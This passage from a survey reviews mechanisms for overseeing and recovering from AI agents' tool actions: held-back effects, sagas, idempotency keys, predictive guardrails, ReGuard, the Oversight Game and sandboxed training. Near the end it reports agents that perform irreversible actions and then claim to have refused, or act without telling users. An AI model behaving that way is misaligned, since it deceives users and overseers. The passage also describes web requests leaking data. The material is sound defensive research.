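Delaying an effect can be better than reversing it. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Its software lets the tools run but makes their effects permanent only once the whole group can safely go ahead. *Cordon* (2026) also holds effects back, and measures the added time on 45 risky workflows. A plain agent took 25.6 seconds on average. Having a person approve every held-back group of effects added an average of 5.8 seconds, or 23%, including the wait for approval.

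*SagaLLM* (2025) deals with actions that have already taken effect by adapting the *saga*, a method from 1980s database research that pairs each step with a compensating step. SagaLLM records each step's inputs, outputs and dependencies, then uses this record to compensate for the steps in a workable order. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) notes that one task may touch local files, a database and a web service, each with its own way of keeping versions, or none. It proposes labelling every change with the task that made it, so that cancelling one agent's task does not undo another agent's work.

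*POLAR* (2026) is the closest match to a recovery check. Before a tool call, it searches a structured description of the system for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call. It rejects any call that falls below a set level of reversibility.

Rewinding an agent's context without undoing its actions can be dangerous. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made outside it, which may be permanent. If the context is cut back to before a payment, the agent has no record of the payment and may make it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt, but this can work only where the environment can be restored.

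Repeated payments can also happen without any rewind. If a server charges a customer but its confirmation gets lost, the agent cannot tell whether the charge went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such losses in 12 business workflows, running each trial once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs but recovered from the lost confirmation in only 47% of the same trials. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

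The best remedy was an *idempotency key*, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. On the three workflows whose servers supported such keys, agents always recovered without creating duplicates. On five others with no protection, every retry policy that did not first check the outcome was risky, and simple retrying caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. The main study used two small language models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but Sah and colleagues found that commercial models had the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. An agent's success rate at its task is therefore poor evidence that it can serve as its own trusted policy.

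Few systems have any of these mechanisms. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that rollback of effects outside the agent was even less common.

### Predicting the consequences of a tool call

If nobody has listed a tool's effects, a second language model can try to predict them. *SafePred* (2026) uses one to look for short-term and long-term risks before an agent acts, and reports safer behaviour with prediction models of several sizes.

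*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four language models. In one setting the agent could read the predictions as advice, and in another the predictions could block an action until the agent revised it. The table shows scores out of 100 on office-style digital workflows.

| Agent's model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, with blocking | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, with blocking |
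|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety on these digital workflows with all four models, but giving the models the predictions as advice made two of them less safe. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely with only one model and lowered it with the other three. Blocking also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) on the digital workflows.

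The predictions were unreliable. Because most actions were harmless, models could score well on overall accuracy while missing many of the risky ones. Their forecasts also became less accurate further into the future. Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions and found that some of the safety gain remained, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the prediction contains. These systems also predict only whether something will go wrong, not whether a trusted policy could recover from it.

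Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, train both parts together. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model that takes a text description of the situation and applies the calculation used in the latent safety filters for robots. It supplies a replacement action when failure otherwise looks unavoidable.

One of their tests shows why the check has to look several steps ahead. A shopping agent has to get a cart under $50 before checkout, but can remove at most five items. Suppose the cart holds five items at $12 and five at $6, totaling $90. Removing the five expensive items leaves $30. If the agent removes three cheap items first, it can still succeed, because removing two expensive ones brings the total to $48. Removing a fourth cheap item also lowers the total, but it makes the goal unreachable, because the agent has only one removal left and can get no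 lower than $54.

ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded from seven with no special training, but eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

The larger test used a simulated car that an agent steered by answering multiple-choice questions. Driving by itself, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for a version of the guardrail with direct access to the car's true position. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. Its check let through 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail.

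Pandya and colleagues also paired a good recovery policy with a check that looked only one step ahead. The recovery policy succeeded in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it barely helped as a backup because the check usually triggered it too late. A check that stopped the simulation had the fewest failures, but only because the simulated car never had to deal with being stopped in front of an obstacle.

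ReGuard needs a simulator that gives the actual outcome of each action. Pandya and colleagues say that building one for online services remains an open challenge. Outcomes on these services depend on other people and other companies' software.

### Learning when to ask a person

When an action can't be reversed or compensated for, the remaining trusted policy is a person, whose time is limited. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without an approval request.

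In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) train an agent to choose when to ask a person for oversight. At each step the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can correct the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

Both players share one reward. In a simple grid world, they lost 50 points for each unsafe action, 0.1 each time the agent asked and 0.1 each time the person oversaw. If oversight always prevents the harm, asking and overseeing together lose 0.2 points but avoid an expected loss of 50 × p points, where p is the chance that the action is unsafe. Ignoring later effects, this is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.4%.

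Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent that gains by acting without asking cannot make the person worse off. With a shared reward this follows directly, since both gain or lose together. They also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight, and that neither the person nor the agent can reduce that oversight further on their own without losing safety.

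Training is not guaranteed to find the safe pair. If the agent never asks and the person never oversees, neither gains by changing alone, so learning could settle there while unsafe actions continue. In the grid world, the two players started out asking and overseeing about half the time, which gave them a chance to discover that doing both together helped. Unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero.

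The main experiment used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, in which the tools are emulated. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and overseer. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% and 2.7%. If their lapses are independent, about 8 in 1,000 risky steps would go ahead without oversight.

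The overseer in this experiment was a language model, and the task's rules made its oversight effective whenever the agent asked for it. The larger difference from trusted policy oversight is that nobody can override an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati chose this design to study what makes an agent willing to defer, but irreversible actions need a check that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

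*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, so an evaluator has to read the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents acted more readily when an action could be undone, and often didn't tell the user they had acted. Of 12 agents that acted in one version of the test, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An undo is of little use if nobody learns it is needed until after the saved copy expires.

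### Training in a disposable copy

Most of these systems protect agents that have already learned their task. No AI developer appears to have published evidence of testing each action for recoverability while training a software agent. Pandya et al. and Overman and Bayati both trained in simulation, where mistakes had no real consequences.

A common alternative is *containment*, which limits what the agent can affect. An agent that trains on a disposable copy of a computer system can explore freely there, because resetting the copy undoes everything inside it. Containment resembles bounded exploration more than trusted policy oversight. The reset does not affect anything outside the copy, so it cannot recall a message or repair another organisation's server.

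Designers can combine the two by letting the agent do anything inside the copy and applying a recovery check to every call that could reach outside it. The check should treat such a call as unrecoverable unless someone has tested how to reverse it. Even calls that seem only to read need checking, because a request for a web page can carry private data out. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 29 recorded attacks on agents. A rule covering only calls that write data would have paused 18 of them for approval, and extending it to web requests made after the agent had read data would have paused all 29.
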